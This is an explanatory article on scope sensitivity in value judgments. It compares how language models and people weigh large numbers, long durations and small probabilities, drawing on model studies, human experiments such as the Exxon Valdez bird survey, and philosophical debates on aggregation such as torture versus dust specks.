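# How language models weigh very large numbers, long durations and tiny probabilities in value judgments

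## What it means for a value judgment to respond to scale

Many judgments about which outcome is better depend on a quantity, such as how many people a disaster kills, how long a benefit lasts, or how likely a plan is to work. Scope sensitivity is how much a valuation changes when the quantity at stake changes and all else stays the same. Language models now make such judgments, and users can ask them about quantities of any size. For example, a user might ask whether saving a million people is better than saving a thousand, and by how much. Nearly everyone agrees that saving the million is better, but people disagree about how much better. If every life counts the same and the lives add up, it is a thousand times better, but some moral views give a smaller figure, and so do many off-the-cuff answers.

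A valuation is scope-insensitive if it barely changes when the quantity changes greatly. *Does Chat-GPT display ‘Scope Insensitivity’?*, an early and informal blog post, tested this in gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model long since superseded. The blogger asked what share of its revenue a company should spend on a problem affecting some percentage of its workforce. Above 25% of the workforce, the model gave the same answer every time, even when the problem was four times as widespread. The effect vanished when the blogger asked all the questions in a single chat, where the model's context included its earlier answers. Much newer models show a similar gap between separate evaluation (rating each outcome alone) and joint evaluation (rating several side by side).

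### Language models as judges of outcomes

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages of training that give language models from Anthropic and its competitors their dispositions. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum conversations. Predicting a speech well requires some grasp of the speaker's beliefs and aims, so a pre-trained model can imitate many kinds of people, including their values. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that the assistant's replies in dialogues with a user are more likely to be helpful, accurate and thoughtful. Neither stage necessarily teaches the model how much better it is to save a million people than a thousand. Its answer to that question probably reflects how people write about large numbers and whatever its developers happened to reward.

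A model judge is a language model whose verdicts score outcomes or plans. Its main attraction is cost. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on building systems that score answers during training, describes model judges as a cheap and scalable proxy for human evaluation. It also lists known faults: verdicts shift with the position and length of the answers under review, and repeated assessments of the same answer can disagree. Developers still use these judges. When Anthropic announced a new statement of intended values for its model Claude in January 2026, it reported that Claude ranks possible responses and that these rankings can help train later versions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers, describes a shift from human annotators to synthetic data and model judges.

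These judges mostly score pieces of text. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued more broadly that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. Barnett also argued that people would soon be able to ask a successor about any outcome and treat its answers as an adequate specification of human values. Barnett did not argue that GPT-4 cared about bringing about good outcomes.

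An average person's judgment may be the wrong target. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a standard called coherent extrapolated volition. As *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes it, the standard directs a superintelligent system to work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and less confused, and had more time to deliberate. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that this requires solving the whole problem of extrapolating from actual wants to idealized ones. Asking a model judge what people would approve of after ideal reflection, and using its reply, seems like a shortcut. For choices of ordinary size, the reflective answer may often be close to the one people already give. Large numbers are harder because people's unreflective answers are often scope-insensitive.

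### Four shapes of value function

A value function v(N) gives the value assigned to N units of a good or harm. Researchers and philosophers mostly discuss four shapes of this function.

The proportional function is v(N) = βN, where β is the value of one unit, so each additional unit adds as much as the one before. The power function is v(N) = βN^ρ, where ρ is the magnitude exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the proportional function, and with an exponent of 0, value does not depend on N. With an exponent between 0 and 1, each additional unit adds less than the one before. The logarithmic function is v(N) = a ln N + b, so every tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3a. A bounded function never exceeds a fixed ceiling, however large N becomes. One example is v(N) = VN/(N + K), where V is the ceiling and K is the number of units at which value reaches half the ceiling.

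The table gives the value of saving N people as a multiple of the value of saving a thousand. In the logarithmic row, b is zero, and in the bounded row, K is one million.

| Shape | Thousand | Million | Billion | Trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Power, ρ = 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 63 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bounded | 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

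The bounded row shows why tests on modest quantities can mislead. From one person to a thousand, the bounded function multiplies value by 999 and the proportional function by 1,000, a difference too small for any realistic experiment confined to that range to detect. At a trillion people, the two functions differ by a factor of about a million.

For the power function, the effect of a millionfold increase in N is easy to work out, since it multiplies value by 1,000,000^ρ:

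- With ρ = 0.95, value grows about 500,000 times.
- With ρ = 0.2, it grows about 16 times.
- With ρ = 0.03, it grows about 1.5 times.

Exponents this far apart do occur. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose small sums of money, on a scale from −50 to +50, and fitted power functions to the ratings. For OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, the exponent was at most 0.03. For Moonshot AI's kimi-k2.5, it was 0.20 for gains and 0.17 for losses when the model rated each sum in a separate prompt, and 0.96 and 0.87 when it rated all the sums together. If those exponents held over a millionfold range, rating the sums together instead of separately would move kimi-k2.5 from the 16-times case to near the 500,000-times case for gains. It is unknown whether they would hold, since the sums covered only a sixtyfold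 range, from £0.20 to £12, and the ratings were of money rather than lives.

Small errors in the exponent also matter more as the range widens. If N doubles, an exponent of 0.95 instead of 1 multiplies value by 1.93 instead of 2, which would be hard to notice. Over a millionfold increase, the same error halves the result. A single exponent may also not describe the whole curve. For example, a power function fitted to the logarithmic row of the table would need an exponent of about 0.14 near a thousand and 0.05 near a billion.

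### Ratings, choices and exchange rates

Studies of scope sensitivity measure different things, and a model can look insensitive on one measure and sensitive on another.

A rating scale has a maximum, which limits how much ratings can increase with the number of people saved. If a model gives 95 out of 100 to saving a thousand people, it can give at most 100 to saving a million, so its magnitude exponent must be below 0.01. Flat ratings may therefore come partly from the response format. The choice of numbers on the scale also affects ratings. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that models scoring the same text on different scales gave different results even after conversion to a common range.

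A forced choice makes the model pick one of two outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented pairs of outcomes, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. A single choice reveals an order and nothing more. Every function in the table puts a million above a thousand, and so does a power function with an exponent of 0.03. To recover sizes, Mazeika and colleagues repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and treated the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. The probability of choosing x over y is then

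P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² its variance, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The more lopsided the choices, the larger the inferred gap in utility. This works best when choices are mixed. If a model picks the million every time, that comparison shows only that the gap is large relative to the noise, and the estimate has to lean on comparisons with other outcomes.

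Gambles also test how a judge responds to size. Suppose a judge who weighs outcomes by probability times value must choose between saving a thousand people for certain and a 50% chance of saving N. With a proportional value function, the judge is indifferent when N is 2,000. With ρ = 0.2, N must be 32,000, and with ρ = 0.03, about eleven trillion. A model whose choices followed its flattest ratings would therefore refuse almost every gamble. Marks and Vollberg's models generally did not. Kimi-k2.5 and four others took the gamble in 94% or more of the cases where its expected payout was higher than the sure sum, and in 10% or fewer of the cases where it was lower. A plausible reason is that a choice always puts two amounts side by side, as joint evaluation does. Whatever the reason, a model that gives flat ratings may still respond to size when it chooses, at least for small sums of money.

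An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that a judge treats as equal to a given number of another. Researchers usually infer it from choices instead of asking for it. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic function to each good and looked for the quantities at which two goods had equal utility. If goods i and j have the same slope a, the rate is constant:

Nⱼ / Nᵢ = exp( (bᵢ − bⱼ) / a ).

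If the slopes differ, the rate changes as the quantities grow, so a rate measured at a hundred units may not hold at a billion.

Exchange rates also depend heavily on how flat the value functions are. Suppose a judge values one unit of good i at 1.5 times one unit of good j, and both goods follow power functions with the same exponent, ρ. The judge would then trade one unit of i for 1.5^(1/ρ) units of j. That rate is 1.5 when ρ is 1, about 7.6 when ρ is 0.2, and about 740,000 when ρ is 0.03. A mild preference between two goods can therefore produce a very large exchange rate if the judge barely responds to number, and we cannot tell from the rate alone how much of it comes from the preference and how much from the weak response to number.

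### Knowing the order and giving weight to it

A model can recognize that a million is more than a thousand and still give the difference hardly any weight. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran the closest available test of this in *Incoherent Values?*. They used 100 "ladders", each made up of seven versions of one outcome ranked from worst to best. When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then had models compare each version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each, and checked whether its win rate ever fell as the version improved. Only 59.5% of the resulting curves showed no fall in win rate.

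That criterion is strict, since a fall from 0.50 to 0.48 counts as a failure, and most curves did rise overall. On average, the best-fitting curve that moved in only one direction accounted for 93% of the variation. Still, the models ordered the versions almost perfectly when asked to do so directly, but got part of the order wrong when they had to weigh the versions against something else. The ladders varied the quality of an outcome, and Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that could change only in quantity, so they did not test whether the same gap appears for quantities such as a thousand lives and a million.

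In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) examined how models with roughly seven to eight billion parameters internally represent numbers from 1 to 1,000. The spacing was close to logarithmic, so 10 and 100 were about as far apart as 100 and 1,000. Durations from one second to one year showed the same pattern, yet the two main models did no better than chance when asked to compare durations. An orderly internal scale did not guarantee correct comparisons, let alone sensible weighting. Frontier models are far more capable, so the failure to compare durations probably does not carry over to them.

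### Quantities beyond human experience

A number of beings can be "beyond human experience" well below a trillion. About eight billion people are alive today, and nobody has met more than a tiny fraction of them. Governments make decisions that affect hundreds of millions of people, but they rely on statistics rather than personal acquaintance. A trillion beings is more than a hundred times today's human population, and no person or institution has ever made a decision for a population of that size and seen how it turned out.

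A human life is the natural measure for durations. The longest on record lasted 122 years, and writing is roughly 5,000 years old. People can plan for their grandchildren and sometimes build things that stand for centuries. A million years is about 8,000 times as long as the longest recorded life, and no one has lived with the consequences of a choice for even a small part of that time.

Tiny probabilities are also hard to judge from experience, in their case because the events almost never happen. Someone who made a thousand choices a day for eighty years would make about 29 million of them. If each choice carried a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, there would be about a 97% chance that no disaster ever happened. That person could not learn to distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion, even from a lifetime of feedback. Engineers and insurers calculate with very small probabilities,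 but their calculations measure the size of a risk, not how much weight it deserves.

Models learn from text written by people with these limits, and large numbers are rarer in that text than small ones. Cacioli counted about six million occurrences of whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in a collection of web pages and found that frequency fell roughly as the 0.77 power of the number. At that rate, a number near 1,000 appears about one two-hundredth as often as the number 1. Neither the count nor the test of internal representations went beyond 1,000.

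It is hard to say what a correct value judgment would be at extreme scales. At ordinary scales, a researcher can compare a model's judgment with those of people who know the situation or have lived with similar decisions. People can answer survey questions about a trillion beings or a one-in-a-billion chance, but they have no experience of such cases, and later events will not correct their answers. Agreement between a model and a survey could mean only that the model and the respondents are both scope-insensitive. If the standard is instead what people would approve of after ideal reflection, there are no data, because nobody has completed that reflection.

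Researchers can still test models indirectly by checking whether a model's answers about a trillion beings are consistent with each other and with the value function it appears to use for a thousand. These tests measure only consistency, so a model that applied an exponent of 0.03 at every scale would pass them.

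## Scope insensitivity in people

Economists and psychologists have studied scope insensitivity in people since the 1980s, mostly with questions about thousands or hundreds of thousands of victims. Only some of the best-known results have held up when other researchers repeated the experiments.

### Birds in oil ponds

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected a dispute over how much the public valued wildlife that most people would never see. Economists estimate such values with contingent valuation, which means surveying people about what they would pay for something with no market price. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), a study funded by Exxon, tested whether the answers depended on how much wildlife was at stake.

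The researchers recruited respondents in two shopping malls and gave each a booklet about migratory waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. The booklet described a rule that would require owners to cover the ponds with wire netting. Respondents then stated the most their household would pay each year, through higher prices, to prevent the deaths. Three separate groups read that the netting would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

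| Birds saved each year | Respondents | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The two endpoints imply a magnitude exponent of ln(88/80) / ln(100), or about 0.02. Nobody should have expected an exponent of 1, because a proportional response would have raised the mean to $8,000 a year, which few households could afford. But even an exponent of 0.2 would have raised it to about $200, far above the actual $88.

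The estimate is imprecise because individual answers ranged from nothing to $1,550. By a rough calculation from the standard deviations, any exponent from about −0.05 to 0.10 is compatible with the two means. Desvousges and colleagues also fitted two statistical models that accounted for respondents' age, hunting and other characteristics, and the implied exponents were still very low. One model gave means of $59, $59 and $71, which imply an exponent of about 0.04, and the other gave $81, $80 and $123, which imply about 0.09.

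However, the booklets also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl. A respondent who cared mainly about the survival of the whole population could reasonably have seen all three losses as minor. The researchers included the percentages because people in earlier focus groups had often worked them out.

In a companion survey, some people considered a program to limit the damage from small oil spills, and others considered one that covered both small and large spills. The larger program did everything the smaller one did, yet the mean payment was $95 for the larger and $144 for the smaller. The median was $50 for both.

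### Psychophysical numbing

Psychophysical numbing is the tendency to value saving a given number of lives less when more lives are at risk. The name comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow with physical stimuli. In some studies, perceived brightness grows with the square root of a light's intensity, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright.

*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes an earlier study that found a similar curve for the perceived size of wars. The exponent was 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed about twice as large. When the same totals appeared as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99.

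If people value lives on such a curve, preventing deaths in a large disaster should seem less worthwhile than preventing the same number in a small one. With an exponent of 0.32, cutting a death toll from 11,000 to 6,500 would count about ten times as much as cutting it from 250,000 to 245,500, although both would save 4,500 lives.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested this prediction in three experiments. In one, 54 students compared programs that a government might fund. Two of the programs would each provide clean water and save 4,500 Rwandan refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with programs for transport and employment. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers meant a preference for the refugee program, the average was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. When asked directly, 44% of the students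 said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 14% preferred the larger camp, and 42% had no preference.

In the next experiment, 162 students judged whether to send a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive. The scenarios stated that the plane would meet 45% of the need in a small camp and 2% in a large one. Students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and they chose to send the plane 93% of the time for small camps and 59% for large ones. These figures leave out the 17% of students who thought the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp.

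In the last experiment, 165 students said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. They answered for three diseases, which killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students required more lives saved for the deadlier diseases, with median answers of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number for all three diseases, and their median answer was 100, so they were willing to pay far more per life.

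These experiments test the value function only indirectly, because they vary the number of lives at risk and keep the number saved fixed. A student could favor the small camp because it is more satisfying to solve half of a problem than a fiftieth of one, and we could not infer from that how the student values 4,500 lives against 45,000.

The results have also not replicated consistently. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 participants in the United States and Britain. The plane experiment replicated twice. The experiment with the competing programs failed to replicate three times, and each time participants preferred saving people in the larger camp to saving the same number in the smaller one. It is unclear why the two designs gave opposite results, but numbing may depend on stating the percentages prominently, as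 the plane scenarios did.

### Identified and statistical victims

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to help a particular person than to help people known only through statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for completing an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some participants read statistics about starvation in Africa and gave $1.17 on average. Others saw a photograph and a short description of one girl, and gave $2.83 on average.

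Half of the participants had first read a passage explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. These participants gave $1.26 after reading the statistics and $1.36 after reading about the girl. The passage made donations more consistent only by reducing what people gave to the girl.

A girl with a photograph differs from a famine statistic in many ways besides number. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, tested four possible causes:

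- we know vivid details about an identified victim;
- the victim will certainly die without help;
- the decision comes after the accident instead of before it;
- help can save a large share of the people at risk.

They found that the share of the group affected mattered most. For instance, 120 people who will die in a plane crash this year are a tiny fraction of everyone who flies, but after the crash they are everyone on board. The refugee experiments show the same concern with proportions. But *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found in one experiment that people gave more to build a house for a needy family if the charity had already selected the family than if it was about to do so, even though donors did not learn who the family was in either case.

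More recent work casts doubt on the effect as a whole. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, tried to replicate the experiment with the photograph and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that the effect explained an estimated 0% of the variation in their results, with 0.3% as the upper end of the 95% interval.

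*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure and reviews the wider literature. A 2016 analysis of 41 results found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. The estimate fell to 0.002 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

The failed replications do not show that people respond well to scale. Majumder and colleagues asked 1,835 Americans about contributing to the medical treatment of either one sick child or eight, with or without identifying details. The average scores for willingness to contribute were:

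| | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | 2.75 | 2.72 |
| Unidentified | 2.85 | 2.70 |

Neither identifying the children nor changing their number made a detectable difference. So this study did not find that a single identified child attracts more help, but its results still look scope-insensitive. Other recent experiments in their review have conflicting results, and in one, three adults received more help than one.

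### Why the numbers may carry little weight

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why people's responses stay flat as numbers grow. They imply different responses to numbers larger than anyone has encountered. The largest numbers tested were 200,000 in the bird survey and 290,000 in the disease experiment, so what follows about billions and trillions is extrapolation.

One explanation, associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is that people imagine a single case and value that image. Respondents picture an exhausted bird with oil on its feathers whether they are asked about 2,000 birds or 200,000. If this is all that happens, the exponent should be zero at every scale. People should assign the same value to a trillion deaths as to a thousand, unless the larger number brings a different image to mind, such as an empty city instead of a hospital ward.

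Another possibility is that feeling rises with the first few victims and then levels off. In *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), Hsee and Rottenstreich found that people who relied on feeling distinguished between nothing and something but responded little to further increases, so value was almost a step function, while people who calculated responded more steadily. Calculation might not help by itself because, according to *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, information that evokes no feeling lacks meaning, and people do not use it in their decisions.

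If feeling saturates, the value function is bounded, and it may approach its bound at small numbers. Suppose feeling follows the bounded function from the previous section and reaches half its maximum at ten victims. It would then reach 99% of its maximum at a thousand victims, and going from a thousand to a trillion would add less than 1% of the maximum. Feeling might even decline as the number of victims grows. Dickert et al. (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, discuss compassion collapse, a rapid breakdown of sympathy when there are many victims. A judge who relied on such sympathy might care less about a trillion victims than about a thousand.

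People may also perceive numbers themselves on a compressed scale, as they do brightness. They would then remain somewhat sensitive to differences at every size. With the exponent of 0.32 from the study of wars, every thousandfold increase would multiply value by about nine, so a trillion deaths would count about 760 times as much as a thousand.

Compression of this strength cannot fully explain the bird survey, because an exponent of 0.32 would have raised the mean payment from $80 to about $350. It does fit the finding that people judged wars almost in proportion to their death tolls when they saw deaths per day, because dividing a large total gives a number in a familiar range. A trillion beings could likewise be described as about 125 for every person now alive, but it is unknown whether that would make anyone's judgments more proportional.

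Finally, respondents may be expressing an attitude instead of stating a price. Someone who cares about wildlife may name a sum that seems like a decent contribution to the cause, whatever the number of birds. The answers in the bird survey look much like this, since the median was $25 in every group and $100 was the most common answer in two of the three. If respondents are expressing attitudes, a larger number should matter only when it changes how serious the cause seems. They might then give a much higher figure for a billion deaths than for a thousand, because most people would regard a billion deaths as a different kind of emergency, but give no more for a trillion than for a billion.

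Attitudes may also best explain the oil-spill survey. Respondents may have found a program for small spills more practical, or just liked the sound of it. If they had pictured one oiled beach, we would expect them to offer the same amount for both programs, and neither compression nor ordinary saturation would make them value the larger program less.

These explanations are compatible, and different people may answer in different ways. For example, some of the students who compared diseases kept the required number constant, while others raised it with the death toll.

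### Seeing the quantities side by side

People usually respond more strongly to quantity when they compare options side by side (joint evaluation) than when they judge one option alone. An experiment that Christopher Hsee published in 1996 used two second-hand music dictionaries. One looked new, and the other had more entries but a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary would pay more if it was the one that looked new. People who saw both would pay more for the one with more entries.

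Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Most people know that a torn cover is bad, but not how many entries a music dictionary should have. Similarly, a person who reads only that 20,000 birds die each year may not know whether that is a lot. The difference is obvious when the person also reads about a group of 2,000. Comparison should also help with a billion and a trillion, since people can see that one is a thousand times the other without having a feel for either number.

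Side-by-side numbers also make it easier to apply a rule such as "save the most lives". In the disease experiment, after the students had set their requirements on separate pages, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues showed them three treatments together, which would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, 15,000 of 160,000, or 20,000 of 290,000. Most students now ranked the treatments by the number saved, and about 16% ranked them by the proportion saved. The change may not be due only to seeing the treatments together, because this task also told students how many lives each treatment would save instead of asking them for a number.

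People's judgments in joint evaluation may not match what they value when they act. Charities often ask for help with one disaster at a time, and a person who would rank two disasters correctly side by side may still give the same amount to each when the appeals arrive months apart. A respondent who sees two versions of a question that differ only in a number may also guess that the researcher expects the number to matter.

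People also find it easier to rank outcomes than to judge how much better one is than another. *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* reports evidence that feelings are better suited to ranking options than to rating them, and offers this as a partial explanation of scope insensitivity. Someone might be sure that saving 200,000 birds is better than saving 2,000, yet offer $90 to save the larger number and $80 to save the smaller. In that case, joint evaluation would have corrected the ranking but left the amounts far from proportional to the number of birds. Whether the amounts should be proportional is a separate moral question.

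### What it takes to pass a scope test

The bird survey had practical consequences because courts and regulators can use contingent valuation to set damages for pollution. According to Desvousges, the survey figured prominently in the deliberations behind the *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993). The panel required such surveys to pass a scope test, in which independent groups value different amounts of damage and their answers must differ.

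Richard Carson is among the most prominent of the economists who use contingent valuation and defend it. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports a large survey that asked a national sample of US households what they would pay to prevent another spill like the Exxon Valdez. Carson and other defenders reply that many contingent-valuation surveys pass scope tests, and that failures often reflect poor design. They say respondents need a clear description of what they would get and a believable way of paying for it. Defenders have also criticized the bird survey for recruiting people in malls and for describing all three losses as small percentages.

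They also point out that economic theory does not require proportional payments. Incomes are limited, and people may reasonably care less about protecting the hundredth lake than the first.

These are fair objections to treating the bird survey as typical. Still, Kevin Boyle, one of its researchers, wrote in 2010 that showing a response to scope was still difficult. Boyle thought that comparing answers from separate groups was an unusually hard test, because shoppers in real markets can compare the alternatives. Many researchers have since moved to choice experiments, which show each respondent several options with different amounts of damage. Boyle cites evidence that responses in these experiments are more sensitive to scope, but also that they may overstate what people would really pay by more than older surveys do.

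Passing a scope test also requires little sensitivity to scope, because the difference between groups only has to be statistically significant, and a large enough sample can make a very small difference significant. Desvousges and colleagues calculated that the adjusted means of $59 and $71 would have differed significantly if each group had contained about 1,000 people instead of about 270. The bird survey could therefore have passed with an exponent of 0.04.

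*Contingent Valuation*, an overview of the method, illustrates scope insensitivity with people who would pay $25 to protect one lake, $27 to protect ten and $28 to protect 200. The amounts rise with the number of lakes, but critics doubt that the diminishing value of additional lakes could explain why they rise so little.

The critics therefore want evidence that responses are large enough, and they propose an adding-up test. Suppose A and B are two parts of a program. The most a person would pay for both should equal the most they would pay for A, plus the most they would then pay for B, once A is in place and paid for:

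WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, given A),

where WTP means willingness to pay. The rule allows for limited income, because the person has already spent money on A when deciding about B. It also allows for diminishing value, because the person already has A. It does not require payments to be proportional.

The lake example shows how a survey could pass one test and fail the other. If one lake is worth $25 and ten lakes are worth $27, nine more lakes should be worth only $2 to someone who already has the first and has paid for it. If a researcher put that situation to a separate group and they offered about $25 for the nine extra lakes, the parts would add up to $50 and the whole to $27. The answers would then reflect a failure to take in the quantity rather than a lack of interest in more lakes.

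The adding-up test is harder to run than a scope test. Respondents have to imagine that the first part of a program already exists and that they have paid for it. Some may ignore this or refuse to believe it, so a failure could come from the wording of the survey. The test also does not measure whether a consistent judge cares enough about large numbers. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and truly has an exponent of 0.02 should value the next 18,000 birds at less than $4, and would pass the test by giving that answer.

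## Should value grow in proportion to numbers?

A model that values saving a million lives only slightly more than saving a thousand is mistaken only if value should grow faster with the number of lives saved. Philosophers disagree about how fast it should grow. Some think harms to different people simply add up, others think the total has an upper limit, and a few think harms to different people can't be added together at all.

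### Adding, averaging and refusing to add

On an additive view, each person contributes an amount that depends only on how well that person's life goes, and the value of an outcome is the sum. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, write it as

V = Σ X(w) · f(w),

where w is a level of lifetime welfare, X(w) is the number of people at that level, and f converts welfare into value. Total utilitarianism uses f(w) = w. Critical-level views use f(w) = w − c, so adding a person improves the world only if that person's welfare is above c. Prioritarian views use a function that flattens as welfare rises, which gives extra weight to the badly off. These views disagree about welfare but agree about number: a million identical harms are a thousand times as bad as a thousand of them.

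Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average welfare. This gives the same ranking as total welfare when the options contain the same number of people, but the rankings can differ when the number varies. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with welfare 1. One option raises them all to 2, and another leaves them at 1 and creates n more people with welfare 1.5. The second option has the higher total once n passes about 6.7 billion, but the first has the higher average however large n is.

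Under bounded aggregation, each additional harm of a given kind counts for less than the one before, and the total approaches a limit. Lexical views rank some harms, such as torture, above any number of lesser ones, the way a dictionary puts every word starting with A before every word starting with B.

Other philosophers reject adding up value across people. John Taurek argued in 1977 that the larger number does not in itself give us a reason to save five strangers instead of one. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, a recent draft paper, develops an analogy from Taurek's later work. Usain Bolt is a better sprinter than two ordinary runners, and it makes no sense to ask whether their combined sprinting ability exceeds his. Perhaps the moral importance of what happens to different people can also be compared but not added. The draft acknowledges the opposing intuition that a thousand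 deaths are disastrous in a way that one death is not.

Limited aggregation is a compromise. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) sets out an influential version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. On this view, a person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing against it. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

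Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are relevant by asking what people may do for themselves. Someone may use their own resources to avoid becoming paraplegic, even if those resources could save a stranger's life, but may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. So enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can.

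Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% said that neither could, and only 4% said that both could. The sample does not represent the public, or even philosophers in general, but anyone who scores a model against an additive standard should expect many thoughtful people to reject that standard.

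*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* challenges the compromise by asking how bad it would be if a googol people (10^100) each waited a few extra minutes for a show to start. If the delay matters enormously, our intuitions about small harms to many people are badly wrong, and we should not rely on them to conclude that the show should stop for a stagehand who has collapsed. If it matters little, small harms do not seem to add up even when there is no more serious harm to weigh against them. A defender of limited aggregation could answer that how much the delay matters depends on the alternatives, but the draft rejects this answer as baffling.

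These disputes are mostly about trading one kind of harm for another. The views are closer when only one kind is at stake:

| View | Badness of N identical harms to existing people | Can enough headaches outweigh a death? |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Proportional to N | Yes |
| Averaging | Proportional to N | Yes |
| Bounded | Rises toward a ceiling | Only if the ceiling is high enough |
| Lexical | Usually proportional to N | No |
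| Limited aggregation | Proportional to N | No |
| No aggregation | No total exists | No |

Someone who refuses to trade a death for any number of headaches can still think that a million deaths are a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths. Defending a response that stays the same as the number of deaths grows requires either a view that puts a low limit on how bad the total can be or a view that doesn't add harms together.

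### Torture and dust specks

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to choose between fifty years of torture for one person and a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye for each of 3^^^3 people. The notation stands for a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, about 7.6 trillion levels high. Many readers chose the specks. Yudkowsky thought the torture was the lesser evil, and the main argument for this has three premises:

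1. However many people suffer a harm, it would be worse if enough people suffered a slightly smaller one.
2. If one outcome is worse than a second, it is also worse than anything the second is worse than.
3. A finite series of small steps leads from torture down to a dust speck.

It follows that some number of specks is worse than the torture. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) illustrates the steps with scalding water in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. It seems worse to put 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees than one person in water at 200 degrees, and worse still to put 10,000 people in water at 199.98 degrees. The series continues until the water is only uncomfortable.

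The numbers in this argument soon exceed trillions. If each hundredth of a degree requires a hundredfold increase in people, reaching 110 degrees takes 9,000 steps and 10^18,000 people. A trillion people would reach only 199.94 degrees. The hundredfold increase is generous. An additive judge would need far fewer people, but could still think that a trillion specks are less bad than the torture. Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds, so if each second of torture is a million times as bad as a speck, it takes about 1.6 quadrillion specks to equal the torture.

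The argument also does not show that value is proportional to number. Suppose badness grows as the number of victims raised to the power 0.2. Multiplying the number of victims by 100,000 would then multiply the badness by ten, which easily makes up for a slight reduction in each person's pain. The argument excludes ceilings and lexical rankings but is compatible with any value function that grows without limit.

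### Thresholds and ceilings

Someone who rejects the first premise may believe in a threshold, such as the point at which pain becomes unbearable and the sufferer would do anything to stop it. *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, the blogger's follow-up post, objects that whether pain is bearable may depend on trivial things, such as the color of the light in the room, so a change of lighting could matter more than an enormous increase in the number of victims.

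The follow-up also discusses an analogy from Avi Parrack, a colleague of the blogger. Someone warms a thimble of water very slightly and adds much more water, then does this again and again. Each step seems to leave more water, but eventually it all evaporates. Bentham's Bulldog replies that water evaporates because heat sets off a physical process, whereas a moral threshold would give enormous importance to a tiny difference without any such process.

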